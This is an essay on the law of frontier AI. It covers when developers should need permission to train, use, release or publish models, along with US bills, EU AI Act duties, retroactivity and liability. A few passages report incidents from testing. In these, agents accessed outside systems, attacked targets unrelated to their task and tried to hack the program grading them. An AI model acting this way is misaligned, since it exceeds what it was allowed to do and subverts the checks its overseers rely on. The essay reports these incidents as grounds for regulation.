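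Developers know the dates of scheduled tests in advance, so they can reduce the cost by having other work ready for the chips in case the model fails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies should consider how long tests realistically take when they schedule assessments. If a good test takes five days and the plan allows two, testers will have to choose between a delay and a poor test.

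Competition adds to the pressure, and it was Anthropic's reason for giving up its commitment to pause. A law that set the same stopping line for every developer would reduce this pressure, because a company that stopped would know that its rivals had to stop at the same score. It would help less if some rivals were in countries without such a law.

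## Permission at internal use or release

A law could leave developers free to start and finish training runs, and require permission only for what they do with the resulting model. If the law set a capability threshold for use, developers could measure the finished model and know whether it met the threshold before deciding whether to use it. With the same threshold for training, they would know only after the training had taken place.

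Suppose a law covers any model with at least a 10% chance of scoring 150 on a capability index. If developers must apply before training, when their forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the law covers models expected to score above about 137. If they apply after training, when tests measure the score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the threshold rises to about 147. A developer that forecasts a score of 142, and whose finished model then tests at 142, would have to apply under the pre-training rule but not under the post-training one.

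### Where the gate can stand

A law can require permission for any of four acts, the last of which is publishing the model's weights (its parameters).

| Act that needs permission | What a refusal can still prevent | Whether the developer can undo the act |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the developer's staff | Harm by agents working inside the company's systems | It can stop the use, but not reverse what the agents did |
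| Use in AI research | Faster development of the next model | It can stop the use, but keeps the discoveries |
| Release to customers | Misuse by outsiders | It can withdraw access |
| Publication of weights | Copying, and removal of safeguards | No |

An authority could reasonably approve a model for customer use but refuse to let the developer publish the weights. Staff use is harder to separate from use in AI research, since much of the work at an AI company is AI research.

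OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Both are company reviews, so the model can move on without an outside authority's agreement.

American lawmakers first focused on release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill under which a Department of Energy program would have kept advanced systems out of interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

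### Anthropic's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. The government could block training, internal deployment, or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The proposal therefore keeps a duty to assess risks at the start of training, but doesn't require companies to wait for permission.

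These principles seem stricter than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The speed limit would temporarily bar anyone from using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It has pledged that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

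A waiting period is easy to administer because nobody has to decide whether the model is safe. For the same reason, it ends on schedule even if the tests went badly, unless the agency steps in.

It also slows research by less than its length suggests, since researchers carry on with the previous model. If research proceeds at speed v₁ with the old model and v₂ with the new one, a wait of w days costs

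w × (1 − v₁/v₂)

days of progress at the new speed. If the new model made research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait would cost about 4.7 days and a 90-day wait would cost 30. Häggström, a mathematician who considers 14 days hopelessly short, imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. The six waits would come to 84 days, but on these assumptions they would cost only about 28 days of progress.

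Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates the effect with a much more detailed model. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these median estimates are very uncertain, and would like a longer wait.

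Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The comparison is a little unfair because this is a single delay, while the 14-day wait would apply to each new model. Still, the estimate suggests that a rule meant to slow AI research should restrict what researchers can use rather than when a run starts.

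The pledge's 14 days begin after training, so it does not clearly stop researchers from using a strong checkpoint while training continues. Post-training also has no natural end, so a company could argue about when the 14 days began. A statute could close both gaps by barring research use from the first checkpoint that beats the previous model until a fixed time after the developer freezes the final version.

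If Anthropic released a model on the first day, rival companies could use it for their own AI research while Anthropic's researchers waited for permission. A law could make the rivals wait too, but a provider often cannot tell what a customer's code is for. Requiring permission for research use therefore works best if release has to wait at least as long.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, but none had become law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, in a release that Targeted News Service also carried. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules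 for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gate | Approval before release | Power to block a dangerous model, without binding federal standards | Tests before internal or external deployment, against government standards |
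| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on the growth of capability | No | No | The government may require them |

The MONITOR Act has the clearest approval requirement, because a developer knows that it needs approval to release a model. The revised FRONTIER Act requires less of a developer whose model looks safe, but the developer cannot be sure that the government won't intervene. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the July version, called it "a visibility bill at heart" backed by a strong enforcement threat.

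The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, since its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could deploy it. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on inputs such as compute. CAISI could also demand meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

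A developer can comply with a bound on inputs from the start of a run, but not with a bound on capability. But if the capability bound applies to use, the developer can hold back an unexpectedly strong model until the limit rises to its level. If the model is ΔS points better than the one at the starting date and the bound allows r points a year, the developer can deploy it ΔS/r years after that date.

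Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, scored 169.9 in June 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 in November. If the bound allowed 16.6 points a year, the frontier's average pace, Anthropic could not use the November model until about June 2027. If the bound counted only released models, Anthropic could use it in-house immediately. Companies would apparently set the bounds themselves, so CAISI would need the power to reject a generous one.

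The draft's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. If models improved by 16.6 points a year, they would gain about 25 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency powers as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model that was worrying but did not meet that description might therefore be used or released before the ordinary permission requirement took effect.

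Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI only to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking would not delay anything, but it would provide a baseline for any later requirement to get permission before using AI systems for research.

### Which models have to apply

A permission requirement based on measured capability still needs a rule for which models to measure. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used training compute to decide this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later substantial modification, and set stricter tiers for developers that had spent more on AI over the previous 36 months.

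At release, the developer knows how much compute the run used, so it no longer needs a 30% margin. But a threshold of 10^26 would still exclude the example run, even if its model turned out to be the most capable in the world, and would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Screening by compute at that level therefore loses much of the advantage of waiting for a measurement.

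Companies can screen models by capability instead of compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal compute threshold, unlike the separate framework the company wrote with the EU's law in mind. A statute would be less burdensome if it required a short standard test for every model above, say, 10^24 FLOP, and a full application only for those that score highly.

### Measurement and cost

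The best argument for requiring permission later is that the authority can judge a trained model instead of a plan. It can repeat the company's tests, try other prompts and tools, and ask for more attempts at a dangerous task, none of which is possible before training.

Developers of harmless models also save time. A 30-day wait before the example run could cost up to $14.4 million in idle chips. If permission is required at release instead, the chips can start other work while the authority decides. If the authority refused one model in twenty, the wasted training would average about $550,000 per run, or 5% of the $11 million training cost. Delayed sales would add to this cost, but mostly for models that needed a review.

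These savings depend on a competent authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier framework in which CAISI had to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. An agency that can run three 30-day evaluations at a time finishes about 36 a year. If companies submitted 50 models in a year, about 14 would be released without a finished evaluation. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, harmless models would be held up and the agency would have little reason to hurry. It would be better for a missed deadline to mean approval for models with low scores and refusal for those with high ones.

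Even a prompt and well-informed agency would face arguments over close cases. Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. A company could check its compliance with such a cap before starting an experiment.

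### A model that already exists

The main objection is that a dangerous model would already exist by the time the company asks for permission. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the example run's model take up 400 gigabytes, so a thief could copy them onto a portable drive and use the model without the authority's approval. Refusing permission does not remove this danger, since the company may keep the model in the hope of getting permission next year. When the authority refuses, it should therefore also instruct the company either to encrypt the weights and store them offline or to delete them.

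A model may also act before it reaches any gate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that, in the incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he believes that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe.

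A gate on release or staff use would have done nothing about this, because a developer has to test a model before it can apply for permission. Testing therefore needs its own safeguards, which the developer must choose before it knows the results. It has to base them on something it can declare in advance, such as planned compute, or on tests of earlier checkpoints. A later gate can replace permission to train, but the developer still needs security during training.

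Refusing permission after training is also politically harder than refusing a plan, because the company has already paid for the model. The example run costs $11 million, and the largest runs cost far more. The company will also have promised the model to investors and customers by then. An authority could reduce this pressure by publishing its standards before training starts, so that developers at least know what could lead to a refusal.

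### Calling use "testing"

A company could put a new model to work and call it a test. The excuse would be plausible because some real tests look just like work. For example, testers can only find out whether a model can replace AI researchers by giving it research to do.

Large-scale use would be detectable because it takes far more computation than testing. The example run's model needs about 4×10^11 FLOP to generate a token, so ten thousand test attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take 4×10^20 FLOP. Running 10,000 copies as research assistants for 14 days, at 50 tokens a second each, would take about 2.4×10^23 FLOP, or about 600 times as much. A rule could allow each model a set amount of computation for testing and require the company to justify anything above it.

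An allowance would not catch a researcher who asks the model one very good question. Testers could make such a question less useful by setting research problems the company has already solved and keeping the answers away from the teams that train models. Embedded evaluators with access similar to employees' would be well placed to check. External safety auditors could also check, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them.

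### Keeping the model in-house

If only release needs permission, a company can keep its best model to itself for as long as it likes. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model was about 7 points ahead of its best released one. Companies used to have a strong commercial reason to release their models, but it is weaker now that a model can repay its cost by helping to develop the next one. Amodei says such help has driven much faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026.

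For this reason, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in asking the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act draft would provide this. An approval requirement that begins at release, as in the MONITOR Act, does not cover earlier internal use, although the government's power to block dangerous models may narrow this gap.

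A rule requiring permission for internal use must define when that use begins, since the engineers who train a model run it from the first day. The rule could let them test and fix the model freely, but require permission before anyone gives it a task whose output the company intends to keep. A coding agent would then need permission to change the company's software, but an engineer could read a few sample answers without it.

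### Releasing in steps

A developer could offer a model to ten customers as a "preview", then to a thousand, and say each time that the real release was still to come. Gradual release is otherwise a good idea, because it limits harm while the developer learns how people use the model. The law could keep this benefit by counting access by the first outside user as a release. Permission would then cover a stated number of users, with a quicker review for each increase.

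Small improvements are harder to handle. Anthropic gained 16.4 points between Fable 5 and its November model. If it had made that gain in five steps of about 3.3 points, and the law defined "significantly greater" as a gain of 5 points or more, no step would have triggered a waiting period. The authority should therefore compare each version with the last one it approved, rather than the one just before it. Permission should also list the tools that come with the model. Otherwise, a developer could get a weak version approved and, a week later, add the software that makes it dangerous.

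### Moving the work abroad

A developer would find it fairly hard to escape a release gate by moving abroad, because it would still need permission to sell to customers in the country. The July FRONTIER Act applied to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which seems to include a foreign company with American customers.

A rule requiring permission for internal use is much easier to evade. A company could send the example run's weights to a foreign subsidiary in a little over five minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Researchers there could use the model to improve the company's training code and send back only the code, which would look like any other software. The law should therefore make a company responsible for what its affiliates do with a model anywhere in the world, and require it to record which models helped develop each new training method.

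Neither rule would bind an unrelated company in a country that requires no such permission. Amodei would deal with this partly through export controls on chips and partly through talks with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would probably require an international agreement.

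## Duties imposed after the result is known

A requirement to get permission at release or internal use applies to a model that already exists. A legislature can act even later by passing a law about models that developers have already trained, and a developer can discover after a run that an existing law covered the run. Courts do not treat all such duties as retroactive, and they distinguish between three situations.

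A legislature might punish a developer for a training run that was lawful when it happened. It might impose new duties on a developer that still has the model, such as encrypting the weights from next month. Or it might announce a condition before the run, such as a capability score, and enforce it once the score is known.

### What courts allow

Courts are strictest about retroactive laws punishing acts that were lawful at the time. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime when they committed it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied then (reproduced on the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's page *Article 7 of the ECHR*). The US Constitution bars both Congress and the states from passing such "ex post facto" laws. Under either rule, a country that made it a crime in 2027 to train a model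 with more than 10^24 FLOP could not prosecute a developer for doing the example run in 2026.

The American ban on retroactive laws covers only criminal punishment, as the Supreme Court decided in *Calder v. Bull* in 1798. The European ban can extend further, because the European Court of Human Rights considers a penalty's severity and purpose as well as its label. The court has treated a large competition fine as criminal when applying the right to a fair trial. The EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, but its own Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar ban.

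A later law can also help a defendant. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the Convention* (2024) describes the principle that courts apply a later criminal law if it is more favorable to the defendant. A developer on trial for exceeding a compute limit could therefore benefit if the legislature raised the limit before the final judgment.

Civil law is more flexible. According to *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)*, an encyclopedia article, American legislatures can generally pass retroactive laws if they make their intention clear. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products et al* (1994). Barbara Landgraf resigned after a co-worker sexually harassed her. The law at the time gave her no right to damages. Congress created one in 1991, while her appeal was pending, but the court refused to apply it to harassment that had already happened.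 Courts presume that Congress does not mean to increase liability for past conduct unless it says so.

The presumption does not stop a legislature from regulating what people do in future with something they already own. The court noted in *Landgraf* that judges can apply a new law to a pending case when deciding whether to order or forbid future conduct. A law requiring every holder of a powerful model to secure it from next month would thus have a strong legal basis, even for models trained years earlier. Congress can sometimes go further. In 1976, the Supreme Court let it make coal companies compensate miners who had left the industry before the law was passed, because the law spread the cost of an existing disease among those who had profited from the work.

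A duty that depends on a fact discovered after a training run began can loosely be called a *retroactive duty*, but the law imposing it is not retroactive in the legal sense if it was in force before the run. Article 7 protects people who could not have known the law, but a developer facing a capability threshold may know the law and still not know what its model will be able to do.

### Laws that nobody can obey

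In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, which include passing retroactive laws and demanding what people have no power to do. Fuller argued that a system that failed completely in any of these ways would not be a legal system at all, because people could not use it to guide their conduct.

A duty triggered by a test result is much easier to defend when it requires a feasible act than when it makes the training run itself unlawful. If a rule requires a developer to secure a model within a day of its scoring above 150, the developer cannot know in advance whether the duty will arise, but can prepare for it and carry it out if it does. A ban on training any model that turns out to score above 150 comes close to demanding the impossible, because a developer can be sure of obeying it only by staying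 far below the frontier.

Strict liability makes people pay for harm even if they were careful. Fuller argued that it does not demand the impossible when it applies to a particular dangerous activity, such as blasting, because people know about the added cost before they start and can decide whether the activity is still worthwhile. A legislature could treat frontier training the same way, but this would not justify criminal punishment for an unforeseeable result.

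The EU's rules on fines largely follow this distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that took reasonable care and still missed a duty should therefore avoid a fine, although the Commission can still require it to comply.

### When the EU's duties begin

The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But its guidelines also require a provider to comply from the moment its model meets the condition for systemic risk. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP partway through training meets that condition weeks after its lifecycle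 began.

The two statements are fairly easy to reconcile when the crossing is planned. The provider knows the run will cross the threshold, so the Commission can expect it to assess risks and protect the model from the first day. When the crossing is unplanned, it would be unreasonable to demand the stricter measures for days when the provider had no reason to think they applied. The guidelines do not spell this out, but the sensible reading is that the provider must take those measures from the crossing onward, and that its risk assessment must then also cover the earlier part of the run.

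The Act also may not cover any training before a model reaches the market, because it excludes research, testing and development before that point. Apollo Research concludes in a summary that this exclusion covers pretraining and post-training that come before any deployment, internal or external. The memorandum it summarizes, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), gives arguments on both sides about models that companies use only in-house.

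The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the research exclusion puts testing beyond the reach of the EU AI Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment when something enters the market.

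If those lawyers are right, releasing a model triggers duties after the fact. A developer could train a model without having any duties, then have to account for its whole lifecycle upon release. That would be tolerable for a company that always meant to sell the model, since it could prepare. But a company that trained a model for research and later decided to release it might not have kept the records it needed.

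### The example run on day 29

Suppose a faulty log misses a fifth of the tokens in the example run. The developer plans to stop at 8×10^24 FLOP, which it expects to reach on day 23. When the logged total falls behind schedule, the developer assumes its chips are running slowly and continues. The developer ends the run on day 29, when the logged total reaches 8×10^24 FLOP, but the true total is just above 10^25. An audit finds the mistake on day 60.

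The two-week notice period has expired. The European Commission's text of Article 52 contains no requirement that a provider know about a crossing that has already happened, so the period began on day 29 and the notice was due on day 43. The risk of a fine depends on whether the developer was negligent in keeping the faulty log. The developer would have to explain the error, since the Commission asks providers below the threshold to monitor their compute closely and the run took six days longer than planned.

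| Duty | What the developer can still do on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | File the notice, 17 days late |
| Evaluate the model | Test the finished version in full |
| Assess risks during training | Test earlier versions, if it saved the checkpoints |
| Protect the weights | Secure them from now on, and search old access logs for signs of theft |
| Document the training | Reconstruct it as far as the records allow |
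| Report serious incidents | Report any it can still identify, but late |

Most of the duties that the developer can no longer meet had to be met at a particular time. It cannot go back and guard the weights on day 40, or test a checkpoint it has deleted. A developer that had saved checkpoints and access logs would be in a much better position, even if it had never expected to need them.

### Designation by the Commission

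The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, and its reason for doing so determines when the provider's duties begin. If the model crossed the compute threshold and the provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the date the model crossed it. If the model never crossed the threshold but the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider.

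In the faulty-log case, the threshold was public before the run, so designation enforces a condition announced in advance. If the developer had instead stopped at 8×10^24 FLOP and the model had turned out to be exceptionally strong, the developer would have had no fixed number to check. The Commission would be imposing new duties on the developer of an existing model, although it does not backdate them.

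Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page shows that the legislators considered both models whose systemic-risk status nobody had known and models whose providers had failed to notify the Commission. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to either kind. The provider of a model designated for its capabilities or impact can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal, if it has new, detailed and objective reasons.

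That interval is long for a company that believes the designation was a mistake, although it could challenge the decision in court in the meantime. It is also long for the Commission if the evidence arrives slowly. If a provider has no duties for a model in January and the model is designated in June, the provider has had five months without having to meet the stricter standards.

### Models older than the rules

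The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. *Article 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that was still training a model when the duties began had less time. If the model had crossed 10^25 FLOP or was going to, the Commission expected a notice within two weeks, by 16 August 2025.

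Both rules attach new duties to existing work without punishing anyone for having done it. The Commission also does not require providers to retrain an old model or make it unlearn data if this is impossible for past actions, if some information about the data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must use their copyright policy and the public summary of their training data to disclose and justify such gaps.

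The transition rules may contain a loophole. The Commission applies the later deadline to an old model throughout its lifecycle, and counts further training by the same provider as part of that lifecycle. A provider could therefore take a model released in July 2025, add extensive reinforcement learning, and apparently still have until August 2027 to comply. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much such training can add to an old base model. It would have been better to apply the later deadline only to the model as it stood on the starting date, and the normal deadlines to any later version that was substantially more capable.

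### What a late duty can achieve

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists measures the Commission can still request after a model has been trained, from risk mitigation to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recall as an option for extreme cases.

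Since July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has also set detailed rules for using these powers. It lets the Commission demand access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial review suggests a breach.

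| Measure after training | What it can achieve | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Makes a later theft harder | Copies that thieves already have |
| Testing | Reveals capabilities and flaws | Harm before the test |
| Limits on use | Prevents further misuse through the developer | Earlier actions and discoveries |
| Deletion | Removes the developer's own copies | Stolen or published copies, and the knowledge of how to train another |
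| Fines | Discourages the next breach | The model itself |
| Liability | Compensates victims | Losses that nobody can pay for |

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. But a developer that still has the recipe can train a deleted model again. Repeating the example run to day 29 would cost about $14 million, or less than $5 million if training became three times as efficient within a year. An order to delete should therefore also restrict retraining with the same recipe and cover any student models trained on the deleted model's outputs.

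A developer can weaken an order by replacing the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another. If the same training method produced both, withdrawing the first achieves little. Pandit suggests clarifying which mitigations regulators could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. Such a limit could also apply to the provider's next model.

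Duties imposed after the result is known are hardest to enforce when the developer has published the model's weights. A recall can remove a model from a company's own service, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. An authority that needs control over a model therefore has to obtain that control before the developer publishes the weights.

### Rules before harm, or liability after it

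Legislators could also set no rules in advance and make developers pay for harm afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them, and it saves administrative work because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or when victims might never sue successfully.

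The other two conditions strongly favor regulation, although AI developers know more about their models than any authority does. Suppose a safety measure costs $40 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. It prevents an expected $100 million of harm, so it is worth buying. But a company with only $5 billion to lose would save just $5 million in expected damages, so liability alone would give it no financial reason to pay for the measure. A company would need more than $40 billion in assets to have such a reason.

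Even a rich company would have too little reason to act if victims often could not trace the harm to its model, and attackers who use a stolen model have a strong incentive to hide where it came from. If victims could prove which model was responsible in only one case out of four, the company's expected saving would be $25 million, still less than the measure costs.

Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer before training, but no insurer could cover the worst outcomes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where a much larger, uninsurable disaster could easily have happened. Developers would then pay heavily for near misses, but only if a near miss occurs before the disaster and a victim sues.

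The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Gori notes that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. For AI, Gori asks whether it should be enough that the developer didn't want to lose control of the product, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the loss. The second approach seems much better, because liability would do nothing to encourage good security if theft excused the developer completely.

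Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares laws by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a limit of 10^25 FLOP, is fixed before anyone acts, while a court decides much of the content of a standard, such as "take reasonable care in training", afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply and follow, so they make sense when the same situation comes up often.

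Suppose a detailed rule costs $20 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each run, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply to each run. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 39 runs. If changing methods forced regulators to rewrite the rule every year, it would still be cheaper than the standard at 50 large runs a year, but not at 10.

Shavell's and Kaplow's arguments together support a mixture of rules, standards and liability. A simple compute rule can identify beforehand which runs need attention, and a standard of reasonable care can cover details that nobody thought to include in the rule. Liability can cover the remaining harm, up to what the company or its insurer can pay. A developer that followed the rule should not automatically escape liability, because it may have known about a danger that the rule missed.

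### When under-declaring pays

A company that only wanted to maximize profit would declare too little compute if

V > p × F

where V is what it gains by avoiding the duty, p is the chance that the authority finds out, and F is the penalty. An EU notice does not require the developer to wait, so V may be small there. Under a law that required permission before training, V could be much larger.

Suppose such a law imposes a 30-day wait and uses the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example run, leaving the chips idle for 30 days costs $14.4 million. If the new model would bring in $500,000 a day, the delay costs another $15 million. The table treats a euro as a dollar and shows how likely detection must be to make cheating unprofitable.

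| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance needed, idle chips only | Chance needed, idle chips and lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $15 million | 96% | Cheating pays even if detection is certain |
| $1 billion | $30 million | 48% | 98% |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 5% | 10% |

The fines look adequate for large companies but quite inadequate for small ones. The penalty could also be well below the maximum, because the Commission must consider proportionality and the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

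The chance of detection is hard to estimate. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the European Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as its preferred first tool. But Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. An employee who knows the real token count is probably more likely than an inspector to expose a company that misreports it.

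A developer that stays silent also risks more as time passes. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if the breach continues, the five years begin only when it stops. If staying silent counts as a continuing breach, as seems natural, the developer could not rely on the deadline passing. With a 5% chance of discovery each year, the total chance would be about 23% after five years and 40% after ten. If the maximum fine depended on turnover in the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a company that had meanwhile grown from $1 billion to $10 billion in turnover would also face a maximum ten times as large.

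A better penalty would remove the gain directly. If the authority discovered that a developer had skipped a 30-day wait, it could bar the model from use for 60 days on top of the fine, so the developer would lose more time than it had saved. This would also deter small companies, since the length of the ban would not depend on their turnover. It would work poorly against a developer that had already made its money from the model, so the authority would also need the power to recover profits.

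### Finishing before anyone can object

A developer with enough chips could complete a run before its notice is due. A run with ten times as many chips as the example would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. At the same speed and utilization, any cluster of more than about 20,700 chips could reach that total within the EU's two-week period.

If a training run finished before notice was due, the developer would still owe the duties afterwards, but the authority would have had no time to react. The law could require notice before the start whenever the planned cluster could reach the threshold within the notice period. Developers can apply this test in advance because they know how many chips they have, and only those with clusters that fast would bear the extra burden.

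### Publishing before designation

A developer below the compute threshold could publish its model's weights as soon as it suspected that the Commission was going to designate the model. People would already have copies by the time the designation came. The law firm Freshfields lists a public repository among the ways of placing a model on the EU market, so the law would still apply to the developer, but it could do little to control the copies already released.

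The Commission's emergency power may not help either, because it requires at least an apparent breach of the Act. A developer that trained a strong model with 8×10^24 FLOP may have broken no rule, which would leave the Commission no grounds to intervene. The power is much more useful against a developer that crossed the threshold and hid it.

The best response is a separate waiting period before publication. A rule could require developers to give the authority 30 days' notice, with test results, before publishing the weights of any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP. The authority could use that time to designate the model or order a delay. Most developers would lose little, since they could give notice while still preparing the release and would not need permission to publish a harmless model after the 30 days.

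### Losing the records

Poor records can protect a provider, because the authority has to prove both how much compute the provider used and that it was negligent. A provider might keep its token logs for only a few weeks, or never record how many synthetic samples it threw away. The Commission can fine a provider for giving incomplete information, but one that doesn't have the information may be able to answer every question honestly and so avoid that fine.

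Record-keeping should start on the first day of any run that could plausibly come near a threshold. The developer would keep its compute logs, note changes of method and file checkpoint hashes as the run progressed. This takes little work, and the developer can do it without knowing how the run will turn out.

The law could then presume that a developer with missing records used as much computation as the remaining evidence allows. If the developer could show only that 10,000 chips had been busy for 23 days, the authority would assume that they had run at their peak speed. The total would be 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, even if an accurate log would have recorded only 8×10^24. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as power readings or invoices. In criminal cases the presumption would have to be weaker, because the European Court of Human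 Rights permits presumptions against a defendant only within reasonable limits.

### A safe harbor for corrections

A developer that discovers its own mistake needs a reason to report it. In the faulty-log case, suppose the authority has a 20% chance of discovering an unreported crossing and would impose a $30 million fine. The expected fine for not reporting is $6 million, so a developer that cared only about money would report the crossing if doing so cost less than that. It would not report the crossing if the fine for doing so were also $30 million.

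Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that a lawmaker can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence by setting the fine for violators who report themselves about equal to the expected fine for those who don't. The developer in this example would pay roughly $6 million if it reported a deliberate breach. A safe harbor could waive the fine for an honest miscount, much as the test-ban negotiators allowed for slight, unintended breaches.

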